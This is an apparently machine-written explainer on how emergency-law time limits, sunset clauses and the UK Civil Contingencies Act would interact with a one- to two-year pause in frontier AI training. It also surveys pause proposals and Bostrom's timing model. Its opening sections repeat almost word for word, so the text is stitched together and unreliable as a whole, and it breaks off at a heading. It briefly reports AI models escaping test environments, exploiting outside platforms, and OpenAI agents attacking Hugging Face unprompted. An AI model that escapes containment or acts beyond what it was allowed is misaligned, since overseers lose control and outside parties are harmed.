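# Emergency-law time limits and a long pause in frontier AI training

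## What are emergency powers, and why do they expire?

Emergency powers are legal powers that let a government make binding orders quickly in a crisis, without first passing an ordinary law. They come from a constitution or from a statute that the legislature passed before the crisis, and governments have used them in wars, floods, epidemics and riots. They usually have time limits, so an order lasts for days, weeks or months and then lapses (ends automatically) unless the legislature votes to continue it.

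In 2026 American officials began to propose powers of this sort for artificial intelligence. The recommendations announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) followed what the governor's office called "dozens of recent incidents" in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A government might want to go beyond shutting down a misbehaving model and stop frontier training, the computing runs that produce the most capable models. A halt is a binding order to stop. It might serve a pause, which is a period of months or years without frontier training, kept in place by any legal or voluntary means.

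Suppose a government wants a two-year pause in frontier AI training. On 1 March it orders every company in the country to stop, under a law whose orders lapse after 30 days, as emergency regulations in the United Kingdom do. By 31 March the order has lapsed, with about 700 days of the planned pause remaining, and any company that kept its chips and its half-trained model can resume training that morning. The rest of the pause depends on renewal, which means extending the order or making a new one in the same terms.

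### How an emergency measure is built

During the COVID-19 pandemic, five members of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, set out how they think emergency powers should work. *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law* (Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues, 2020) defines a state of emergency as a temporary situation in which the executive receives exceptional powers to overcome an extraordinary threat to the country. Under its conditions, a government may declare one only if the powers in normal legislation are not enough. A country whose AI regulator could already stop a training run would therefore have little ground for declaring an emergency to stop one.

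The measure starts with a declaration, a formal finding by the government or the parliament that an emergency exists. The declaration should give its grounds and list the exceptional powers that it opens. (Some laws skip this step and only require ministers to find that certain conditions hold before they make an order.)

An emergency declaration restricts people only once officials apply a specific measure. Alivizatos and colleagues distinguish activating a power from applying it. Activation makes a type of measure available, such as closing industrial sites. Application is the measure itself, such as an order telling a named company to switch off a named cluster of computers. Both must be necessary and proportionate, so a judge could accept that the emergency is real and still find that a particular order goes too far.

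The five would also prefer that parliament declare the emergency, or that a declaration by the executive have no force until parliament approves it. For very urgent cases they accept immediate effect, provided that the declaration goes to parliament at once and parliament can repeal it. Orders that act as legislation should also go to parliament within a set number of days. The five add that parliament should be able to reject single provisions. It could then keep a halt on the largest training runs, for example, and strike out a clause about small ones. They also want the law to specify what happens when parliament refuses approval, because otherwise it is unclear whether the order still binds.

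An emergency measure ends on its expiry date unless it is renewed, or earlier if the government revokes it. In their view, renewal should require parliament's approval first, and a country could require more than a simple majority.

### Three clocks

Saying that an emergency power "lasts 30 days" is ambiguous, because the declaration, the order and the Act behind them can each have their own expiry date.

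Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 to limit a governor's emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, describes the change in a 2026 argument for limits on AI emergency powers. Each country's law determines what happens to emergency orders when the declaration ends. Alivizatos and colleagues argue that emergency legislation issued by the executive should lapse when the emergency ends unless the legislature confirms it.

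Orders made under a state of emergency can have a time limit even when the emergency itself has none. Israel's ordinance of 1948 limited emergency regulations to three months but set no end date for the state of emergency. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, never terminated that emergency, and the country has been under one ever since.

The Act that grants an emergency power can also have a time limit. Legislatures often include a sunset clause, which ends a law, an order or a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. When Australia gave its domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, a set of controversial special powers, the Act provided that they would cease three years after royal assent, with a parliamentary committee reviewing them before that date, according to AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016). In 2020, Belgium used laws with and without time limits at the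 same time. Its parliament granted special powers for three months from late March and did not extend them. But the government based its pandemic restrictions on an article of a 2007 law that, as the Venice Commission's *Observatory on emergency situations* notes, contains no explicit limit on how long a minister may prohibit movement.

A halt on training that relies on the Act, the declaration and the order ends when the first of them expires. Renewing the order has no effect once the declaration has lapsed, and a 30-day order still ends on day 30 if the Act has ten years left. Where the restriction rests on an ordinary statute with no time limit, as in Belgium, the mismatch between a short order and a long pause may not arise. Democracy Reporting International's *Covid-19 and States of Emergency in Europe* found that many European states restricted movement during the pandemic under ordinary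 legislation rather than a special regime. Even laws written for the crisis often had no expiry date. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad, found sunset clauses in 52 percent of the countries whose pandemic measures it tracked.

### Why legislatures set time limits

The simplest reason emergency orders expire is that nobody has debated them. A government or a single minister can decide quickly because, as Alivizatos and colleagues put it, there is less need, or none, to consult and build consensus. But this also skips the steps that earn an ordinary law respect, including the expert legal review that some countries apply to bills but not to government ordinances. With an expiry date, the debate takes place a few weeks later.

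The Cato Institute wants strict time limits on emergency powers over AI. It points out that many American state emergency laws were written with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but define disaster broadly enough to cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. These laws then let a governor suspend statutes and commandeer private property. Cato proposes that a declaration lapse within a short window, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratifies it, and that each renewal require a new vote and new evidence. It answers the objection that emergencies need speed by saying that none of this stops a governor from acting in the first hours. I can't think of anything in the proposal that contradicts this, but the answer doesn't address the period after those first hours, which would make up most of a long pause.

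## What are emergency powers, and why do they expire?

Emergency powers let a government make binding orders quickly in a crisis, without first passing an ordinary law. They come from a constitution or from a statute passed before the crisis, and governments have used them in wars, floods, epidemics and riots. The orders usually last for days, weeks or months and then lapse, or end automatically, unless the legislature votes to continue them.

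In 2026 American officials began to propose powers of this sort for artificial intelligence. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations after what the governor's office called "dozens of recent incidents" in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A government might want to go further than shutting down a model that misbehaves and stop frontier training, the computing runs that produce the most capable models. A halt is a binding order to stop this training. It might serve a longer pause, meaning months or years without frontier training, kept in place by whatever legal or voluntary means.

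Suppose a government wants a two-year pause in frontier AI training. On 1 March it orders every company in the country to stop, under a law whose orders lapse after 30 days, as emergency regulations do in the United Kingdom. By 31 March the order has lapsed with about 700 days of the planned pause left, and any company that kept its chips and its half-trained model can resume training that morning. The government can keep the pause in force only by renewing the order, which means extending it or making a new one in the same terms.

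### How an emergency measure is built

During the COVID-19 pandemic, five members of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, set out how they think emergency powers should work. *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law* (Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues, 2020) defines a state of emergency as a temporary situation in which the executive receives exceptional powers to overcome an extraordinary threat to the country. It also requires that the powers in normal legislation be insufficient, so a country whose AI regulator could already stop a training run would have little ground for declaring an emergency to stop one.

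The measure starts with a declaration, a formal finding by the government or the parliament that an emergency exists. The declaration should give its grounds and list the exceptional powers that it opens. (Some laws skip this step and only require ministers to find that certain conditions hold before they make an order.)

Declaring an emergency does not by itself restrict anyone. Alivizatos and colleagues distinguish between activating a power and applying it. Activation makes a type of measure available, such as closing industrial sites, while application imposes a specific measure, such as ordering a named company to switch off a named cluster of computers. Both stages must be necessary and proportionate, so a judge could accept that the emergency is real and still find that the order against that company goes too far.

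The five would prefer that parliament declare the emergency, or that a declaration by the executive have no force until parliament approves it. In very urgent cases, they accept that a declaration can take effect immediately, provided that it goes to parliament at once and parliament can repeal it. They say orders that function as legislation should also go to parliament for approval, quickly or within a set number of days. They also want parliament to be able to reject single provisions, so that it could, for example, keep a halt on the largest training runs but remove a clause about small ones. Finally, they say the law should state what happens if parliament refuses approval, because otherwise it would be unclear whether the order still binds.

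An emergency measure ends on its expiry date if nobody acts, and the government can revoke it sooner. One view is that extending the emergency past that date should require parliament's approval, and that a country could require more than a simple majority.

### Three clocks

Saying that an emergency power "lasts 30 days" is ambiguous, because the declaration, the order and the Act behind them can each have its own expiry date.

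Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 to limit a governor's emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, describes the change in a 2026 argument for limits on AI emergency powers. Each country's law determines what happens to orders issued under a declaration once it ends. Alivizatos and colleagues argue that emergency legislation by the executive should end with the emergency unless the legislature confirms and extends it.

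Emergency orders can expire separately from the state of emergency. Israel's 1948 ordinance limited emergency regulations to three months but set no end date for the state of emergency. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, never terminated that emergency, and the country has been under one ever since.

Legislatures sometimes also put a time limit on the Act that grants a power, or on the power itself, by adding a sunset clause, which ends a law, an order or a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. When Australia gave its domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, controversial special powers, the Act provided that they would cease three years after royal assent and that a parliamentary committee would review them before then, according to AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016). Belgium used laws with and without such limits at the same time in 2020. In late March,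 its parliament granted special powers for three months, and it did not extend them. But the government based pandemic measures on an article of a 2007 law that contains no explicit limit on how long a minister may prohibit movement, according to the Venice Commission's *Observatory on emergency situations*.

A halt that relies on an Act, a declaration and an order ends when the first of them expires. Renewing the order achieves nothing once the declaration it needs has lapsed, and an Act with ten years left does not extend an order that expires on day 30. Where a restriction rests on an ordinary statute with no time limit, as in Belgium, the mismatch between a short order and a long pause may not arise. Many European states restricted movement during the pandemic under ordinary legislation rather than a special regime, as Democracy Reporting International's *Covid-19 and States of Emergency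 in Europe* points out. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad, found sunset clauses in only 52 percent of the countries whose pandemic measures it tracked.

### Why legislatures set time limits

The simplest reason emergency orders expire is that nobody has debated them. A government or a single minister can decide quickly because, as Alivizatos and colleagues observe, there is little or no need to consult and build a consensus. But deciding this way also removes much of what gives an ordinary law its legitimacy, including the independent legal review that some countries apply to bills and not to government ordinances. With an expiry date, the debate takes place a few weeks after the order is made.

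The Cato Institute wants strict time limits on emergency powers over AI. It says many American state emergency laws were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but often define disaster broadly enough to cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many also let a governor suspend regulatory statutes and commandeer private property. Cato proposes that a declaration lapse within a short window, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratifies it, and that each renewal require a new vote and new evidence. It answers the objection that emergencies need speed by saying that a governor could still act in the first hours. That seems right, but most of a long pause would come after those first hours.

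People who defend such limits have cases like Hungary's in mind. Its government declared a 15-day emergency on 11 March 2020. By 23 March, parliament was considering a bill to extend the emergency indefinitely and let the prime minister rule by decree, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe and European Commission vigilant about state of emergency*.

Legislatures also presume that a crisis is short. Alivizatos and colleagues would reserve emergency regimes for truly exceptional, short-term threats and not use them against dangers that no modern society can fully eradicate, such as common crime, though they concede that nobody can draw the line in the abstract. Frontier training fits this presumption badly. A flood recedes, but if training is dangerous, the danger lies in what companies could build with chips and methods they already have, and neither will be gone in a month. The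 incident that prompts a halt may be over in days, but the reason for a pause would remain.

The last reason is that an expiry date changes who has to win a vote. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, a note in an American law journal, describes a sunset as replacing a presumption that a power continues with a presumption that it stops. To repeal a standing power, the US Congress normally has to get a bill past the president who holds that power, or override a veto with two-thirds of both houses. If the power expires by default, a simple majority in either house can end it by declining to renew it. An expiry date on a training halt would similarly favour the companies that want to resume, because opponents could end the halt by winning a single renewal vote or delaying one past the date.

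### The trouble with a date chosen in advance

The legal scholars Kouroutakis and Ranchordas argue in *Snoozing Democracy* that an emergency law's time limit, or sunset period, should coincide with the emergency. It should give lawmakers long enough to understand the problem and deal with it, but last no longer than the crisis warrants. On the first day of an emergency, nobody knows how long that is. If the expiry date turns out to be too late, the government can revoke the order early, but if it is too early, the government has to renew the order to keep it in force. A missed renewal of a pause on AI training can be hard to repair, because a training run may finish during the gap, and halting training later would not undo the resulting model.

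One alternative is to end an emergency power when a condition is met instead of on a set date. Under California's proposal, officials would rescind a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed, and developers could go to court in the meantime, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. Alivizatos and colleagues think a declaration of emergency that runs until the crisis is over, with no end date, should not count as lawful. An order against a single model is more limited, but the same concern applies to some degree, because the government that issued the order would also be the first to judge whether the danger had passed.

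Other critics think that expiry dates restrain governments too little. Kouroutakis and Ranchordas argue from the history of sunset clauses that legislatures have often extended them beyond the original crisis without a meaningful evaluation, and they call the result "democracy's snooze button". Molloy (2021) adds in *Approach with Caution* that, without effective review, a sunset clause can make it easier to hand over emergency powers while failing to stop them from becoming normal. The Australian case partly fits this argument, because bipartisan support for ASIO's powers depended on the sunset clause, according to AUSPUBLAW. Legislators may accept a power for three years that they would refuse to make permanent. Supporters of an AI pause could use a time limit to get a first halt approved, but they would soon have to defend it again.

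### What human rights law adds

International law also requires emergency measures to be temporary, but only when a state derogates from a human rights treaty, meaning that it suspends some of the rights it has promised to respect. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency* (2001) interprets the derogation article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights as requiring measures "of an exceptional and temporary nature". The emergency must threaten the life of the nation, and the state must have officially proclaimed it. Each measure may go only as far as the situation strictly requires in duration, territory and subject matter. A state that extends its emergency must notify the other parties to the treaty again, through the UN Secretary-General.

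A halt on a business activity will often need no derogation. The Covenant does not list a right to property. The European Convention does protect property, in its first protocol, but lets states control its use in the general interest. A company might claim that training a model is a form of expression, but the UN Human Rights Committee gives freedom of expression as an example of a right that states may restrict even in normal times. The committee also says that ordinary restrictions, such as those on movement or assembly, are generally sufficient in a major industrial accident, which is perhaps the closest thing on its list to an AI disaster.

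So domestic law, rather than General Comment 29, will set the deadline for most halts. A halt must still be proportionate, because the Human Rights Committee requires this of both derogations and ordinary restrictions on rights. A government would therefore have to justify the second year of a halt as well as the first week.

### Stopping a training run and withdrawing a model

A company ordered to withdraw a deployed model can still train the next one unless it is also ordered to halt training. Several American measures and proposals from 2026 cover only finished models or systems already in operation. A presidential order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown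 of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). California's proposed shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that go awry (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

The boundary is not always clear. Models have broken out of tests before release, and a shutdown order might cover a model still in training if it is already doing damage. But such an order has to target a particular system. A pause would also cover training runs that no one has started, which have not yet produced any behaviour to use as evidence.

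Legislators can write laws that cover AI training. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to meet certain duties before beginning to train a covered model, including being able to shut it down fully. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In addition to the shutdown power, his administration's new recommendations include independent testing during training and a separate authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would restrict that way of building models but would not affect other training.

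General emergency statutes may offer a blunter way to stop training. Depending on its wording, a power to close premises or commandeer equipment could let a government switch off a data centre even if the statute never mentions AI. The Cato Institute would exclude commandeering from the powers available for AI incidents.

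## How long would a pause in frontier training need to last?

Two years was only an example. Proposed slowdowns or pauses in AI development range from six months to several decades, depending mostly on what their proponents want finished before training resumes.

### Six months, or a year or two

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. The pause would have covered only the training of models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. The letter asked developers to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety protocols, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not stop.

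More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but developers did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop them, because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), the head of the leading AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would have to spend that time on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that Amodei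 dismissed the 2023 letter as premature because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents. Since then AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to.

Amodei's year or two is the amount of time gained, and he does not want to gain it by halting training. Slowing training is milder than halting it, but it needs a legal basis that lasts longer. A complete halt would have to last at least a year to gain a year, while a rule that held developers to half their usual pace would have to stay in force for two years to gain one and four years to gain two.

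### Pauses that end on a condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed length. It would be "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support (*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted this with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, so a legislator would still have to decide which training runs lead towards it.

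The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has drafted a treaty that would restrict AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

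Their halt could last decades. They concede that five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but think it might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might want the alignment field to have spent years building a record of solving its problems. They might also want agreement that its methods work, controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring.

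The treaty would have unlimited duration, so that world leaders could end the halt early if they decided a shorter one was acceptable. Under emergency law, by contrast, measures expire by default unless they are renewed.

Other plans have dates, but distant ones. The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, which opens with measures meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. During that time governments would build international institutions that can survive geopolitical rivalry, and scientists would work out how to keep advanced AI under human control. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a verified deal between the United States and China under which superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it would follow a cautious decade spent partly on alignment. Companies would keep scaling up under that deal, only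 slowly. One of the plan's proponents, Thomas Larsen, spoke in Axios' *First look* (2026) of spreading development over "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. (In Congress, the Sanders-Casar bill of 2026 contains a pause as well.)

Whether a pause of one or two years would be enough depends on what kind of problem alignment is. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on AI developers' choices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this to mean that operational excellence and moderate caution would make the risk acceptable. If so, a year of better testing and security could achieve a lot. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that many years are necessary. He does not believe that developers are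 a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI speeding up the research.

Lifland would nevertheless pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This pause would have to last as long as the negotiation. That might be far less than the decade the deal itself would cover, but nobody can set an end date in advance.

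### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate the best delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch lengthens the average life when

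(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result leans heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same sum would put the limit at 33 percent.

Waiting makes sense in this model because safety research lowers *x* over time, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly pointless.

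He would also put the delay later. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI across all domains, and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the system itself to study. A halt on frontier training today would therefore use up the delay in a period he considers less productive.

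Bostrom's conclusions depend heavily on whose interests he counts. He leaves possible future generations for later work, but notes that he found in an earlier paper that, if they are counted, even very long delays could in theory be best, provided the delays lower the risk of extinction. People who want to pause for decades often count those generations too, so his figures don't refute their position.

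Others reject any pause. In the November essay, quoted by Lifland, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. President Trump rejected even a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's foreign ministry called American companies' warnings fearmongering and said it had no plans to slow down, White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

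These are serious objections to a long halt by one country, but weaker objections to preparing for one. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", meaning that governments and companies should create the option to hold back even if they never use it. Anyone who admits that survival might require restraint in some scenarios, but doesn't prepare for it, is in effect accepting death in those scenarios.

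### What companies stopped in 2026

According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause frontier training, subject to strict conditions. The stops that followed were much smaller, and each company decided on its own.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for successful behaviour.) The pause covered training that prepared its latest models for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. It continued to release models, and began rolling out a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

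Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. The pause did not cover lower-risk environments, and the company released a new model the next day.

OpenAI went further in late September, saying it would pause training, evaluation and inference involving tool use for its most capable models only. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use covers actions such as browsing or executing code. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

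This last pause resembles the Statement on Superintelligence in form, since it ends when a condition is met. But the company that set the condition also decides when it has met it, and competitors could keep training throughout. All three stops gave engineers time to repair safeguards after specific failures. They are evidence that a developer can interrupt training for a few weeks and recover, but we can learn little from them about a pause of one or two years that binds the whole industry.

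### Thirty days against two years

Anthropic made the suggestion in a 4 June report on the pace of AI progress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the report arguably the month's most important development. According to Fudan University's summary, the length of task that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling about every four months. It had risen from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours.

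If task length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) in *t* months. The table starts from a 12-hour task and gives the results in 40-hour working weeks.

| Time | Doublings | Growth factor | A 12-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 0.25 | 1.2 | 14 hours |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 | 34 hours |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 | 96 hours, or over two weeks |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 | 768 hours, or about 19 weeks |

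An order that lapses after 30 days would therefore hold back at most about a quarter of one doubling, while a two-year pause would hold back six.

The calculation assumes that the trend would have continued without a pause and that the pause stops everything driving it. Neither is certain. The last row lies far beyond any task length that researchers have reliably measured. The results are also very sensitive to the doubling time. The two-year factor would be 256 if doubling took three months and about 11 if it took seven. A model that can handle tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. Danger might rise slowly for a year and then jump when models become able to do most AI research themselves.

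### Progress that a training halt leaves alone

Even if every company obeyed a halt, some progress would continue, because developers also improve their algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year, which would bring it to a ninth after two years. A company training just under their limit of 10²⁴ operations could then match a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ at the start of the pause, about twice what DeepSeek used for R1. A fixed legal threshold would therefore allow more capable models the longer the pause lasted.

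Sudden advances are harder to plan for. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. This is why the MIRI draft also prohibits some research, though it acknowledges that doing so is controversial and normally a bad idea. An emergency order that only tells companies to stop large training runs would leave that research legal. The order might still slow the research, since researchers test new algorithms by training models, but they can do much of this testing on a small scale.

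Chip factories would also keep making chips during the pause. If companies are allowed to keep selling access to their existing models, they would have the money and a reason to buy more chips, which they could use for training on the day the pause ends.

How much a pause achieves also depends on other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates are for catching up to the current frontier, and nobody knows how far that frontier is from superintelligence. But they suggest that a two-year halt by the United States alone would do less to hold back the world's most capable models after the first six months.

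If these leaks let half of normal progress continue during a pause, and developers could use all of it when they resumed, a two-year pause would delay frontier models by one year and a 30-day pause by 15 days. The true share is unknown, and it probably grows with the length of the pause as chips and ideas accumulate.

### What an early end would leave unfinished

After one month, safety researchers could have fixed specific faults, as OpenAI and Anthropic set out to do in August, but they could hardly have settled whether alignment methods work on much more capable models. The government would have no new regulator, since passing the law to create one normally takes longer than a month. International verification would barely have begun. Before inspectors could check how the world's existing AI chips were being used, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would have to find them. Under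 the MIRI draft, they would do this by combining supply-chain records, electricity-use data, inspections and whistleblower tips.

Six months would be long enough for some political progress. When the period named in the 2023 letter ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) cited a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. None of these had yet produced a working regulator. Legislators might move faster with a halt in force and a deadline approaching, but a new regulator would still need staff and technical standards. Safety researchers would get between a quarter and a half of the time Amodei wants. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese developer might catch up after about six months.

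After 24 months, researchers would have had the full period Amodei discusses, and a legislature that acted early could have a regulator at work. Verification might still be incomplete. The MIRI draft relies at first on inspectors with ongoing physical access to the chips, while engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips that would allow less frequent inspections. The alignment field could hardly have built the record of success that Scher and colleagues would like to see before training resumes. In their view and Lifland's, ending the pause then would still be too early.

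A pause that ends too soon still delays frontier training, and the research done during it remains useful. But Bostrom lists ways it could leave the world worse off than no pause. If the pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during it, capability could jump suddenly when training resumes, which would be riskier than steady progress and would leave society no chance to adapt to intermediate models.

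If algorithms became three times as efficient each year during a two-year pause, a training run that would have taken 90 days before the pause would take ten days afterwards on the same chips, or five days on twice as many. Companies would need longer to reach the frontier they would have had without the pause, because each generation of models helps to build the next and they would have skipped several. Some researchers might also have left, and investors might have lost interest.

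How fast developers recover from a pause depends mainly on what happens to the hardware during it. The plan by Scher and colleagues leaves AI chips in existence, which they acknowledge could let a country that breaks the agreement move quickly. If governments decommissioned the chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues judged that too costly and rely on monitoring the chips instead, which works only while the agreement is in force.

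## When does an emergency order run out?

A general emergency order in the United Kingdom lapses 30 days after ministers make it, or sooner if Parliament does not approve it. Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* sets these limits and lets the government make emergency regulations containing almost anything an Act of Parliament could contain. The regulations can prohibit specified activities, so they could halt frontier training.

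No government has ever used Part 2, so this section can describe only the Act's wording, not how it works in practice. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a paper inviting views on the Act, describes the powers as a last resort. Governments usually use emergency laws written for one sector, such as energy or water, instead.

The only time limit in Part 2 applies to the order. The Act has no expiry date, and nobody has to declare a state of emergency before regulations are made. The person making them must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that regulations are necessary to deal with it, and that the need is urgent.

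### Thirty days from the day of making

Under section 26, emergency regulations lapse at the end of 30 days "beginning with the date on which they are made", or at any earlier time the regulations set. The day they are made therefore counts as day 1, even if the restriction takes effect later. Suppose a minister made regulations on 1 March to halt training but gave companies a week to wind down their training runs. The halt would take effect on 8 March and last only 23 days.

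Ministers cannot extend the 30 days, but section 26 leaves them free to make new regulations and does not stop them from repeating the old ones word for word. Each new set of regulations must open with a statement by the person making it, which describes the emergency and declares that the legal conditions hold, that the measures are appropriate and proportionate, and that they are compatible with human rights. Even after a year of halts, that person would still have to declare that the need was urgent. The Act does not limit how many times the regulations can be remade, though a court might.

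A different person might have to make the second order. Normally the monarch makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, a formal order issued on ministers' advice. A senior minister can make them alone only if arranging such an order would cause serious delay. A minister could easily claim this on 1 March, in the middle of a crisis, but would find it much harder at the end of the month, because the government would have known the expiry date for four weeks.

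When the regulations lapse, the ban on training ends, but section 26 preserves anything officials have already done under them. The Act also allows regulations to authorise the confiscation or destruction of property, with or without compensation. If officials confiscated a company's chips on day 20, the company would probably not get them back automatically on day 31. A government could in theory use confiscation to slow training beyond 30 days, but it would have to show that taking the chips was proportionate to the emergency, which would be harder than defending a ban of a few weeks.

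### Seven days for two votes

Parliament has to decide well before day 30. Section 27 requires a senior minister to lay the regulations before Parliament (formally present them) as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse after seven days, counting the day they are laid, unless the House of Commons and the House of Lords have each passed a resolution approving them. Approval lets the regulations run to day 30 but does not restart the 30-day count.

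Either House can therefore end a halt in the first week by voting against it or by not voting in time. If a minister laid the regulations on 2 March and the Commons approved them on 4 March, but the Lords scheduled its debate for 9 March, the halt would lapse at the end of 8 March.

Once both Houses have approved the regulations, Parliament can stop or amend them only if both Houses pass resolutions to do so. AI companies that opposed a halt would therefore have their best chance of stopping it in the first week of each round, when they would need to persuade only one House. Even then, their chance might be poor, since the Lords very rarely rejects ministers' regulations.

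The power to amend lets Parliament reject individual provisions, as Alivizatos and colleagues recommended. An amendment takes effect the day after the second House votes, unless the resolutions name another time.

Ministers may be able to remake an emergency order after Parliament rejects it. Section 27 does not prevent them from making new regulations, and it has no exception for regulations that a House has just refused to approve. On the Act's wording alone, a government that lost the vote on 8 March could make the same order on 9 March and keep it in force for another week or so. That would be a remarkable way to treat a parliamentary vote, and a judge might find grounds to stop it.

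### When Parliament is away

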